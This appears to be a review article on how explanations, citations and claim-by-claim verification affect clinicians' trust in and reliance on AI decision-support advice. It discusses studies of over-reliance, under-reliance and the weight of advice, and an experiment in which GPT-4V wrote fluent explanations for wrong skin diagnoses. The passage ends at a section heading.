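# Explanation and verification as ways to build clinicians' trust in AI decision support

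## How AI advice is presented to clinicians and how trust in it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis to consider, a test to order, or a drug to give. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues explain in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (2020) that the first such systems appeared in the 1980s and that clinicians now mostly use them through the electronic medical record. The systems range from simple reminders to complex risk prediction, according to *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

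Risk scores are the easiest kind of decision support to inspect. The Centor score, which doctors use to judge whether a sore throat is likely to be strep, adds points for a few signs such as fever and swollen glands, and anyone can redo the sum. A machine-learning model trained on thousands of images or patient records outputs a probability that clinicians can't recalculate by hand. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) answers a typed question about treatment in fluent prose, including the drug and dose.

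Trust became a concern because doctors cannot follow how these newer systems work, and advice has no benefit if doctors ignore it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes lack of trust as a key barrier to adoption in mental health care. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, suggests that complexity and opacity may make clinicians less willing to accept advice from AI than from older software. It describes hospital deployments in which patient outcomes did not change because clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement. It also cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with access to a chatbot diagnosed no better than doctors without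 it, even though the chatbot alone did better than the doctors.

Developers have tried three main additions to AI advice to gain doctors' trust. A written explanation states why the AI recommends something. A source citation is a reference attached to an answer or a sentence, which the doctor has to open to check the claim. A verification interface shows the evidence beside each claim so that the doctor can compare the two.

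In the United States checking also has a legal role. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, decision support software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria. One is that its maker intends the clinician to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. (Software that analyses a medical image or a heart tracing fails a different criterion and remains a device, however well it documents its advice.)

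### One recommendation, four ways

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that illustrates the differences. A 24-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after an hour of palpitations. Her pulse is regular at 194 beats a minute and her blood pressure is 104/70. Her asthma is poorly controlled even though she uses her inhaler regularly. The staff have massaged the carotid artery in her neck, which sometimes stops this kind of rhythm, but it has not worked. They must now decide what to do next.

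The rhythm is a supraventricular tachycardia, meaning that it arises above the heart's main pumping chambers, and the usual first drug for it is adenosine. The reference answer is verapamil, because adenosine can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. Yan and colleagues put the case to OpenAI's o3 model in two set-ups. With its tools switched off, the model recommended adenosine. With tools on, it ran a search on the safety of adenosine in asthma and changed its answer to verapamil. (The physicians in the study generally preferred the reasoning of the tool-using version.)

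In shortened form, the verapamil answer could reach the doctor in any of four ways. The barest is an instruction:

*Give verapamil 5–10 mg intravenously over at least two minutes and monitor blood pressure.*

The doctor can only compare this with what she already knows. If she remembers adenosine as the first choice, she sees a disagreement but has no way to settle it.

A written explanation adds the reasons:

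*This is a regular narrow-complex tachycardia. Adenosine is the usual first drug, but it is strictly contraindicated in asthma, and this patient's asthma is poorly controlled. Verapamil is better.*

Now she can check the parts that concern the patient. She can look at the heart tracing and find the asthma in the notes. The statement about adenosine she still has to take on faith or look up, and it could be a hallucination: a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported but reads as fact. (For models that read images, the explanation is often a saliency map, a colour overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the prediction.)

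The wrong answer also came with an explanation, which identified the rhythm, described adenosine as the first-line treatment under standard protocols, and recommended it. This reasoning holds for patients in general, but it leaves out the patient's asthma. A doctor would notice the omission only by thinking about the patient rather than the explanation.

The third version attaches a citation to a 2015 American guideline on supraventricular tachycardia. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages fetched from a document collection, is a common way to produce such citations. The doctor can confirm that the guideline exists, but she has to open a long document and find the right line to check whether it supports the answer, while treating a patient whose heart is beating 180 times a minute.

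In the fourth version the software splits the answer into single claims and puts a passage next to each. Splitting an answer this way and testing every claim against source documents is called atomic fact-checking. Suppose that the documents are the patient's notes and the US label for adenosine, which DrugCentral, an online drug database, reproduces. The display might look like this:

| Claim | Passage beside it | What the doctor finds |
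|---|---|---|
| The patient's asthma is poorly controlled | Notes: poorly controlled asthma despite regular inhaler use | Supported |
| Adenosine is the usual first drug for this rhythm | Label, Indications: restoring normal rhythm in this type of tachycardia | Partly supported: the drug treats the rhythm, but nothing here ranks it first |
| Adenosine is strictly contraindicated in asthma | Label, Warnings: "should be avoided in patients with bronchoconstriction or bronchospasm (e.g., asthma)" | Supported in substance, but too strong |
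| Verapamil is better | None | Needs another source |

In the third row, the explanation's wording for asthma is "strictly contraindicated", whereas the label's is "avoid". The label has a separate list of contraindications, which covers certain kinds of heart block, disease of the heart's natural pacemaker, and known hypersensitivity to the drug, but not asthma. The overstatement does no harm here, because both wordings lead to the same decision for this woman. But a doctor who had read only the explanation would have learned a slightly wrong fact about a common emergency drug, with no reason to doubt it.

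Claim-by-claim display can also miss problems, because it covers only the claims that the answer contains. If the adenosine answer were checked this way against a suitable guideline, its statements about the rhythm and the standard protocol would probably pass, but the display would have no row for the asthma because the answer doesn't mention it.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

The three additions could change how a doctor feels about the advice, what she does with it, or how good her decisions are. These are separate outcomes, and studies often measure only one.

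Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, follow the automation researchers Lee and See in defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most studies of clinicians measure trust as a stated willingness to depend on the AI's advice.

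Kelly and colleagues borrow a distinction between intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that the system's reasoning matches what a competent person would expect, and extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of how well the system has performed. A written explanation can build intrinsic trust, and a table of error rates from a validation study can build extrinsic trust.

Reliance is what doctors do with the advice, whether they follow it, adjust towards it or reject it. Reliance often tracks trust, but not always. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in the diagnostic advice of some AI versions than in the familiar Centor score, yet they were more likely to agree with the AI, so inferring reliance from the trust ratings alone would have given the wrong direction of effect.

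Measures of trust do not always capture what their labels suggest. Yan and colleagues separate "cognitive trust" in the model's reasoning from "behavioral trust" in its decision. This resembles the distinction between trust and reliance, but their behavioural measure is closer to trust. It asked physicians which model's decision they would be willing to adopt, which is a stated intention about a written case.

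Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

A hypothetical example shows why more trust is not always better. An AI gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A doctor follows 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so she responds appropriately 82 times (72 followed, 10 rejected). After the hospital installs a friendlier interface, she trusts the AI more and follows 78 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. Her acceptance rate rises from 82% to 94%, but she still responds appropriately 82 times (78 followed, 4 rejected), because six more patients benefit from good advice and six more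 are exposed to bad advice. If the bad advice is dangerous, the hospital is worse off than before.

Jackson and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from the published experiments. Clinicians who place high trust in an AI that is wrong often enough can perform worse than they would without it. The review therefore recommends that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", which rises and falls with how much the system can help the person using it, rather than for higher trust in itself. By that standard some scepticism is healthy, because an expert who outperforms the software has little to gain from deferring to it.

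### The measures

Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured clinicians' performance with the AI, 20 measured their attitudes and 18 measured their actions. Only five measured all three. A second review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found increases in self-reported trust, confidence or willingness to use the system in 28 of 57 studies, and positive changes in observable clinician behaviour in 11.

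**Trust ratings.** Researchers usually measure trust on a scale from 1 to 5. If five doctors rate an AI's advice 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, its mean trust rating is 3.6. Researchers rate related qualities the same way, and different people may rate each one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians scored language-model answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and potential harm, and flagged hallucinated facts with a yes or no, but ten laypeople rated trustworthiness.

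Trust ratings also depend on the patient the clinician has in mind, so a single average for "trust in AI" would hide differences between patient groups. In a survey of 57 clinicians reported in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% said they would trust AI somewhat or strongly for stable patients on a ward, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care.

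**Over-reliance and under-reliance rates.** The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians follow. In the invented example, it rises from 50% (10 of 20) to 80% (16 of 20). The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that clinicians reject. It falls from 10% (8 of 80) to 2.5% (2 of 80). An overall acceptance rate counts right and wrong recommendations together, so neither rate can be calculated from it alone.

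A doctor who agrees with wrong advice may have been about to make the same mistake unaided, in which case the AI didn't mislead her. A better design collects an answer both before and after the advice. Küper and colleagues did this with 223 dermatologists, who classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, the dermatologists usually kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. They switched in only 139 (10%) of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer in 487 (86%) of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

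Studies define over-reliance differently. Yan and colleagues had physicians rank the answers of three models, and counted over-reliance whenever a physician ranked a wrong answer first. Because a forced ranking always puts some answer first, a physician shown three wrong answers would be counted as over-relying, even if they would never have acted on the one they ranked first.

**Weight of advice.** For quantities such as a dose or a probability, following advice is a matter of degree. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that a person moves:

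weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves from her first estimate toward the AI's advice. If she first chooses 4 units of a drug, the AI advises 2, and she settles on 3, the weight of advice is (3 − 4) / (2 − 4) = 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined if the advice matches her first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

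Calculating the weight of advice requires a clinician's first estimate, recorded before they see the advice. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) had 32 physicians estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts before seeing an AI's estimate. A physician who starts at 60%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and ends at 55% has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The formula doesn't account for how good the AI's estimate was, so it can't establish whether 0.25 is too much or too little.

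Studies measure trust on different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into **Cohen's d**, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If average trust is 3.5 among doctors who see citations and 3.0 among those who don't, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A large d for trust shows that an interface changed the ratings a lot, but not whether the advice deserved that trust.

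Küper and colleagues report that AI support raised the dermatologists' accuracy by an average of 1%, with a Cohen's d of 4.5. That would be an extremely large effect, which doesn't fit the rest of the result. When the same people are measured twice, dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of participants gives d. Here that is 3.3 / √223, or about 0.2, so the 4.5 is almost certainly a mistake and the real effect was small.

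## What clinicians say would make them trust AI advice

Clinicians often say that evidence that an AI system works matters more to their trust than an explanation of how it works. For *Towards HCXAI* (human-centred explainable AI), Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, and the researchers conclude that explainability is not a primary way to build trust. Yet the same people consistently asked for explanations as a tool for their own use. These answers are compatible, because a doctor may want an explanation to look for faults in it.

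The respondents trusted AI more for administrative tasks than for direct clinical decisions, whatever their clinical experience or familiarity with AI. In other surveys, seniority does matter. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, 67 clinicians rated ChatGPT's advice on lymphedema, a chronic swelling caused by poor drainage of lymph. Trainee specialists gave it an average trust score of 6.5 (standard deviation 1.0), and board-certified doctors gave it 5.4 (standard deviation 1.9). The difference is equivalent to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.76, close to the usual threshold for a large effect. The certified doctors' scores also varied nearly twice as much. Perhaps they noticed faults that the trainees missed, but we can't tell from the ratings alone.

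Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to decisions about their care as long as a human oversees it, and that doctors are less comfortable with this.

What these surveys can show depends on how the questions are worded. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects the trust questions that studies have used. Some are neutral, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" Others assume a reason for the trust. One study asked people to rate the statement "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A doctor who trusts the system because it has been right all month has no good way to respond, because agreeing credits the explanations and disagreeing sounds like distrust. Another item asks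 whether the explanation adds to the respondent's trust. This separates trust from the explanation's effect on it, but relies on people knowing why they trust something.

### Explainability in imagined cases

Vignette studies avoid that last problem because participants don't have to say what matters to them. The researcher writes short scenarios that differ in several features at once, asks people to rate them or choose between them, and uses statistics to estimate how much each feature affected their answers.

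Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* reports an experiment in which American adults chose between hypothetical AI-assisted medical visits. The AI's accuracy mattered more to them than any other attribute, including FDA approval and the presence of a clinician.

Those respondents were members of the public, and clinicians might choose differently. For example, clinicians may discount an accuracy figure if they don't know who measured it or on which patients. That would fit the study by Cadena-Yanez and colleagues, whose respondents ranked clinical validation highly.

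Such a ranking also depends on how much each feature varies across the scenarios. An increase in accuracy from 60% to 95% would probably sway anybody. But if a study varied accuracy only from 90% to 92%, and explanation from none to full, explainability could rank first even among clinicians who care more about accuracy.

Vignette studies would be most useful for understanding appropriate reliance if they tested whether an explanation raises trust in an inaccurate system as much as in an accurate one. This requires estimating how the effect of an explanation depends on the system's accuracy, rather than ranking each feature separately, and it usually takes more scenarios.

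A larger difficulty is that people in a vignette study see only a description of the system. If they read that it explains its recommendations, they will probably imagine explanations that are brief, true and relevant to the patient. A real explanation takes time to read and may be none of these. In the case of the woman with asthma and a racing heart, the model explained both its dangerous answer and its safe one. A vignette would describe the system as "explainable" either way. The rating therefore measures how much clinicians value having an explanation, not what happens when they read one.

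Clinicians who rate such scenarios may also have little experience with AI explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% said they received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who plan nurses' shifts received AI advice with and without explanations. Participants said they valued the explanations, and those who found the system more explainable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71). But adding explanations did not significantly raise scores on the trust questionnaire, and it did not change how many suggestions participants accepted or how confident they were in their decisions.

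A correlation that strong can coexist with no effect because it compares people with one another. A participant who liked the system in general would rate it high on both scales, whether or not the explanation had done anything. The eye-tracking contains a less comfortable finding as well. With explanations on the screen, participants spent significantly more time looking at them and significantly less looking at the shift plan, which is where they would have had to look to judge the advice. Rosters are not diagnoses, and a planner has different things at stake from a doctor. Still, the participants had actual explanations in front of them, and their stated preference did not carry over into their choices. (Later sections take up experiments in which clinicians read real explanations of medical advice.)

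Even an honest and well-measured trust rating predicts behaviour only loosely. Among the 223 dermatologists in the skin lesion experiment by Küper and colleagues, self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variance in how much they relied on the AI's advice, according to *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026). So even if an explanation raised clinicians' trust a good deal, their behaviour could change much less.

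### When clinicians want an explanation, and what for

Interview studies can show what clinicians expect from an explanation, but they are too small to estimate how common an opinion is.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Half of the 14 raised the need for explanations, and six said it depended on how complicated the patient or decision was. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns a bed than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Two participants said the need depended on experience. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more because they were still learning. If that is right, the staff who most need explanations are also the least able to notice a bad one. In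 the lymphedema survey, trainees were already the most trusting group.

The interviewers then showed participants output from a model that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The model doesn't explain its predictions, so separate software estimates afterwards which inputs drove them, and different methods can disagree. For one patient, two methods each listed three factors behind the same correct warning. The vital sign that had triggered the alarm was the first method's top factor, but the second method didn't list it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

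The clinicians were not much troubled by the disagreement, provided that the warning was accurate. This suggests that clinicians judge a warning system mainly by whether its warnings come true. If explanations built trust by letting people inspect the reasoning, more of the clinicians would probably have minded that one explanation had missed the main reason.

However, every warning in the exercise was correct, whereas staff on a ward don't know whether a warning is correct when the alarm goes off. A nurse who reads that a patient's breathing triggered the alarm, but sees the patient breathing normally, has reason to suspect a false alarm. Staff who learn to ignore explanations that don't fit the patient lose that clue. The exercise didn't test how the 14 participants would react to a poor explanation of a wrong warning. None of them had used AI-driven decision support, so their answers are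 based on expectation rather than experience. Eleven had used simpler tools, and three had no experience with computer-based ones.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at the start, when clinicians have no record of the tool's performance to go on, and less as staff learn whether it is useful. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, similarly describe trust as conditional and slow to develop, based on sessions with 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina. Only four were physicians, and the others included pharmacists, nurse practitioners and social workers. A breast cancer experiment, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), gives this view some support, since clinicians' trust rose once they had worked with the system, whichever level of explanation it gave.

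The HIV clinicians tried a prototype that showed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus under control, and the features that most influenced the prediction. They used familiar measurements to make sense of the risk, but stressed that social circumstances were central to their own assessment of a patient. Explanations of this type are limited because they can only list features the model received as input. If a clinician thinks a patient will miss doses because of something that isn't in the record, the list may confirm that the model has overlooked it. A clearer explanation would then rightly lower the clinician's trust in that prediction.

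Wu and colleagues used a static mock-up, with risk levels they had set by hand for three illustrative patients, and told participants so. Participants couldn't use it to find out whether the predictions came true. The graphs numbered the visits instead of dating them, which the researchers think may have lowered the explainability ratings. Without dates, clinicians can't tell whether two test results are a month or a year apart, which makes any explanation based on those results hard to follow.

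"Explainable" also covers displays that clinicians judge very differently. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of one prediction, the risk that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen suddenly, which the model had calculated from seven clinical parameters:

- SHAP, a widely used method, divides the prediction among the inputs and draws how far each one pushed the risk up or down. Most participants preferred it, because they could take in the graph easily.
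- A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the model to predict something else. Participants valued it because it pointed towards action.
- An anchor is an if-then rule: as long as a few conditions hold, the prediction stays the same. Participants found it too superficial.

Counterfactual explanations are appealing, but they can be mistaken for treatment advice. If one reads "the risk would be low if sodium were 138 instead of 131", a doctor might try to correct the sodium. But the model has only learned that low sodium and worsening heart failure go together, so raising the sodium might change the model's output without helping the heart. Haas and colleagues therefore warn that anyone who derives treatment steps from counterfactuals needs to interpret them with care. They also suggest presenting explanations in layers, with a quick overview first and more detail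 for those who want it.

*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026), a re-analysis of 2024 Dutch interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, also found that clinicians wanted something to act on. The experts focused on supplying technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output within their existing work and what to do next. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, yet they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when they used such systems. Better explanations would not fix that lack of support. A doctor who thinks her hospital has checked the software has less reason to check it herself, and she may have little support if the advice turns out to be wrong.

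One physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) preferred not to let patients know that an AI tool had helped with a decision, because that might "advertise [that] I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of". The same physician worried that the tool could make patients distrustful. An explanation written for the doctor does not address these concerns, and makes them worse if the patient can see the screen.

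### When doctors already trust the advice

Some clinicians apparently don't start out reluctant to trust AI advice, although all of this assumes they do. A news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty, who are senior hospital doctors, rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed they came from.

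This result seems to conflict with the survey in which doctors were less comfortable than patients with AI-driven decisions, probably because the questions differed. The phrase "AI-driven healthcare decisions" may make doctors think about being replaced, whereas a consultation note is familiar and they can judge it on its content. If so, general surveys overstate how much resistance an explanation has to overcome once doctors have concrete advice in front of them.

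If the AI's advice was as good as the specialists', doctors were right to adopt both equally. When doctors already trust the AI enough to accept most of its advice, explanations can do little to increase acceptance. They are more useful for helping doctors reject wrong recommendations.

Yan and colleagues' comparison of language models, the source of the asthma case, gives some idea of the size of that problem. Physicians generally preferred the reasoning of the model that used tools. They ranked its answer first in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong, and failed to rank it first in only 4.6% of the cases where it was right. Yan and colleagues report 27.4% and 52.9% for the same model without tools. The 52.9% probably exaggerates the physicians' aversion, because only one version could come first when both were right, so the figures for the tool-using model are more telling.

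The clinicians in the Australian interviews expected experience with an AI system to eventually replace explanations as their basis for trusting it. That works only if they notice when the system fails. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian outlet Medical Insider, summarises two online experiments in which Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this with 223 doctors. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug of unproven benefit. For each fictional patient, an AI system indicated whether the patient was likely to be more or less sensitive to the drug. The doctor decided whether to prescribe it and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The doctors often kept following the AI's wrong classifications even though the patients' outcomes contradicted them. In one experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to recognise this.

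## Skin disease: explanations written by a language model

When a patient's outcome doesn't expose an AI's mistake, the doctor has to recognise bad advice from the advice itself. A written explanation might help. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. They gave some participants an explanation and others only the prediction, and some of the predictions were wrong. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026.

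### The tasks and the four displays

The lay participants each decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). A tutorial had just taught them the ABCDE rule, which tells people to look for asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours, a large diameter and change over time. Xu and colleagues chose each person's images so that the AI model's own predictions were right for ten and wrong for two.

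The physicians had a much harder task. They also saw 12 photographs, but had to type in their three most likely diagnoses without a list to choose from. Most of the images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system that appears in the skin. The AI was right for about 79% of the images, which overstates its accuracy. Before the researchers selected the images, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the four conditions) was only 48%.

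Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the prediction and the model's confidence in it, with nothing else
- a saliency map
- three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text.

An image classifier, not GPT-4V, made the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V and told it to list the reasons for it in short bullet points, so GPT-4V wrote reasons for a wrong diagnosis whenever the classifier made one. They also told it to list only criteria that were certain, which they concede may have made the tone more confident.

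The conditions also differed in when participants saw the AI's answer. In half of them, called "human-first", participants gave their own answer to each image, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. In the "AI-first" conditions, they saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered after it had disappeared from the screen.

### What happened to accuracy

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from participants' unaided answers to their answers with the AI. The physicians' column is based only on their first-choice diagnosis.

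| Display | Lay people, all images | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Saliency map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Lay people did best overall with written explanations, mainly because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, lay people would do better with the bare prediction, assuming they reacted to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

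Neither the 4.8-point nor the 6.5-point difference is statistically significant by itself, but the combined difference of 11 points is (p = 0.03). The study is decent evidence that written explanations made lay people follow the AI more closely, and weaker evidence about how much harm this did. Across all four displays, the AI mostly helped lay people avoid false alarms. It raised their accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles but by only half a point on melanomas, which could easily be chance.

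The order was reversed for physicians, with the bare prediction first and the written explanation last. The improvements of 25.8 and 17.7 are in percentage points, not relative terms, and they start from a low base. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right for only 11.5% of images. The improvements also seem to cover only the human-first physicians, about 19 per display, because nobody else gave an unaided answer.

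The physicians were 8.1 points less accurate with the written explanation than with the bare prediction, but with so few people, the gap could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. There is no sign that written explanations made these physicians more accurate, but the study was too small to establish that the explanations made them less accurate.

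### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. Wrong predictions changed their accuracy by about two points at most, whichever display they saw, but lowered lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 points.

The physicians' accuracy was too low for wrong advice to reduce it much. A lay participant who was right about 70% of the time had many correct answers that wrong predictions could change. A physician who was right 11.5% of the time would probably have misdiagnosed nearly all of the two or three images with wrong advice anyway, and replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would not have changed her accuracy. The accuracy figures therefore show that physicians rarely lost a correct answer by following wrong advice, but not how often they followed it.

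Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to deal with the difference in difficulty. The share of "deferential" participants was 6.7 points higher among the students than among the physicians, and it was also higher among people who knew less about skin disease. This is better evidence that training protects people, because everyone did the same task. But the researchers counted participants as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, which would include someone who ignored the AI completely and didn't recognise the rashes. The measure therefore doesn't separate deference from ignorance, and students presumably have more of both.

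The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. People who know less will have fewer right answers on the images that the AI got wrong, so some of that relationship follows from the definition of deference.

The physicians' resilience can also be read less favorably. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time. Their accuracy rises to about 60% if all three of their diagnoses count, so many of them must have listed the AI's answer without putting it first. Even so, they rejected or demoted a lot of good advice, which makes under-reliance the clearest failure of appropriate reliance in these results.

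Written explanations didn't fix this. When the AI was right, physicians who read an explanation gained about 10 points less than those who saw only the prediction. When it was wrong, those who read an explanation did about 3 points better. Both differences could be due to chance, but the first is contrary to the usual hope that an explanation will persuade doctors to accept good advice.

Physicians' confidence rose by 3.5 points with a written explanation, the largest increase of the four displays, even though their accuracy rose the least. However, among physicians who read explanations, the more confident ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suspect that the physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about the case. If they are right, this is a real benefit, because a doctor who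 knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

Participants also rated statements such as "I can trust AI system" on a scale from 1 to 7. Lay people who gave higher ratings were more likely to be deferential, but there was no detectable relationship among physicians. Xu and colleagues used these ratings mainly as a control variable, so the study provides much more evidence about reliance than about whether explanations raise trust.

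Xu and colleagues recruited the physicians partly through online platforms, and the statistical tables include an age group of under 18. At least one participant listed as a physician therefore either entered the wrong age or wasn't a physician.

The evidence that order matters is weaker than the preprint's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the suggestion was wrong, but participants' final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The deferential share was higher when the AI came first, by 8 points on average for lay people and by 19 points for physicians with written explanations. But the physicians' difference shrinks to 12 points after adjustment, and neither group's difference is statistically significant. It makes sense to ask doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's, but this experiment doesn't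 prove that it works.

### Why fluent explanations misled lay people

A saliency map is hard to read, and comparing similar images takes effort. A written explanation is easier to follow because it connects what is in the picture to a conclusion for the reader. Xu and colleagues think this creates an illusion of understanding. They also suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" can make people see an ambiguous edge as irregular.

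In one of their examples, the classifier called a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks unusual but isn't cancer, a melanoma. GPT-4V supplied reasons, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader who checks the photograph may well find that the mole is a little lopsided. The mistake is to treat this as a sign of melanoma, because unusual moles can be lopsided too. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely included invented signs but often appealed to criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. Checking an explanation against the picture would therefore tend to confirm it.

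The study's design probably made this worse. Most lay participants knew nothing about melanoma except the ABCDE rule, which they had learned minutes earlier. The researchers had instructed GPT-4V to follow the same rule, so its explanations used the only test these readers could apply and seemed to pass it.

Poor explanations influenced lay people as much as good ones did. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained around 9 to 11 points more from written explanations than from similar images or saliency maps. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be partly because vague statements are harder to contradict.

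According to Zewe, Xu's own account is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the physicians' first diagnoses being wrong almost nine times in ten. Perhaps having any diagnosis of their own, even a wrong one, gave them a reason not to adopt the AI's. That would explain why they rejected so much good advice and why bad advice did them little harm.

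Lay people and physicians differed in their tasks as well as their training. Lay people chose between two answers, so anyone who doubted the AI had only one alternative. Physicians could choose from hundreds and could hedge by listing the AI's diagnosis second or third. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes the effect of fluent explanations as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. The comparison with medical students supports the claim that the effect fades with training, but the contrast between lay people and physicians exaggerates how much it fades.

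We can't tell from these results how specialists would respond, because the only dermatologists involved were there to rate the explanations. Specialists know how lopsided a harmless mole can be, so they should find it easier to reject a bad argument. They are also right far more often without help, so wrong advice could turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists mostly kept their first answer when the AI disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. This suggests that under-reliance might be the larger problem for them too.

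### Explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning

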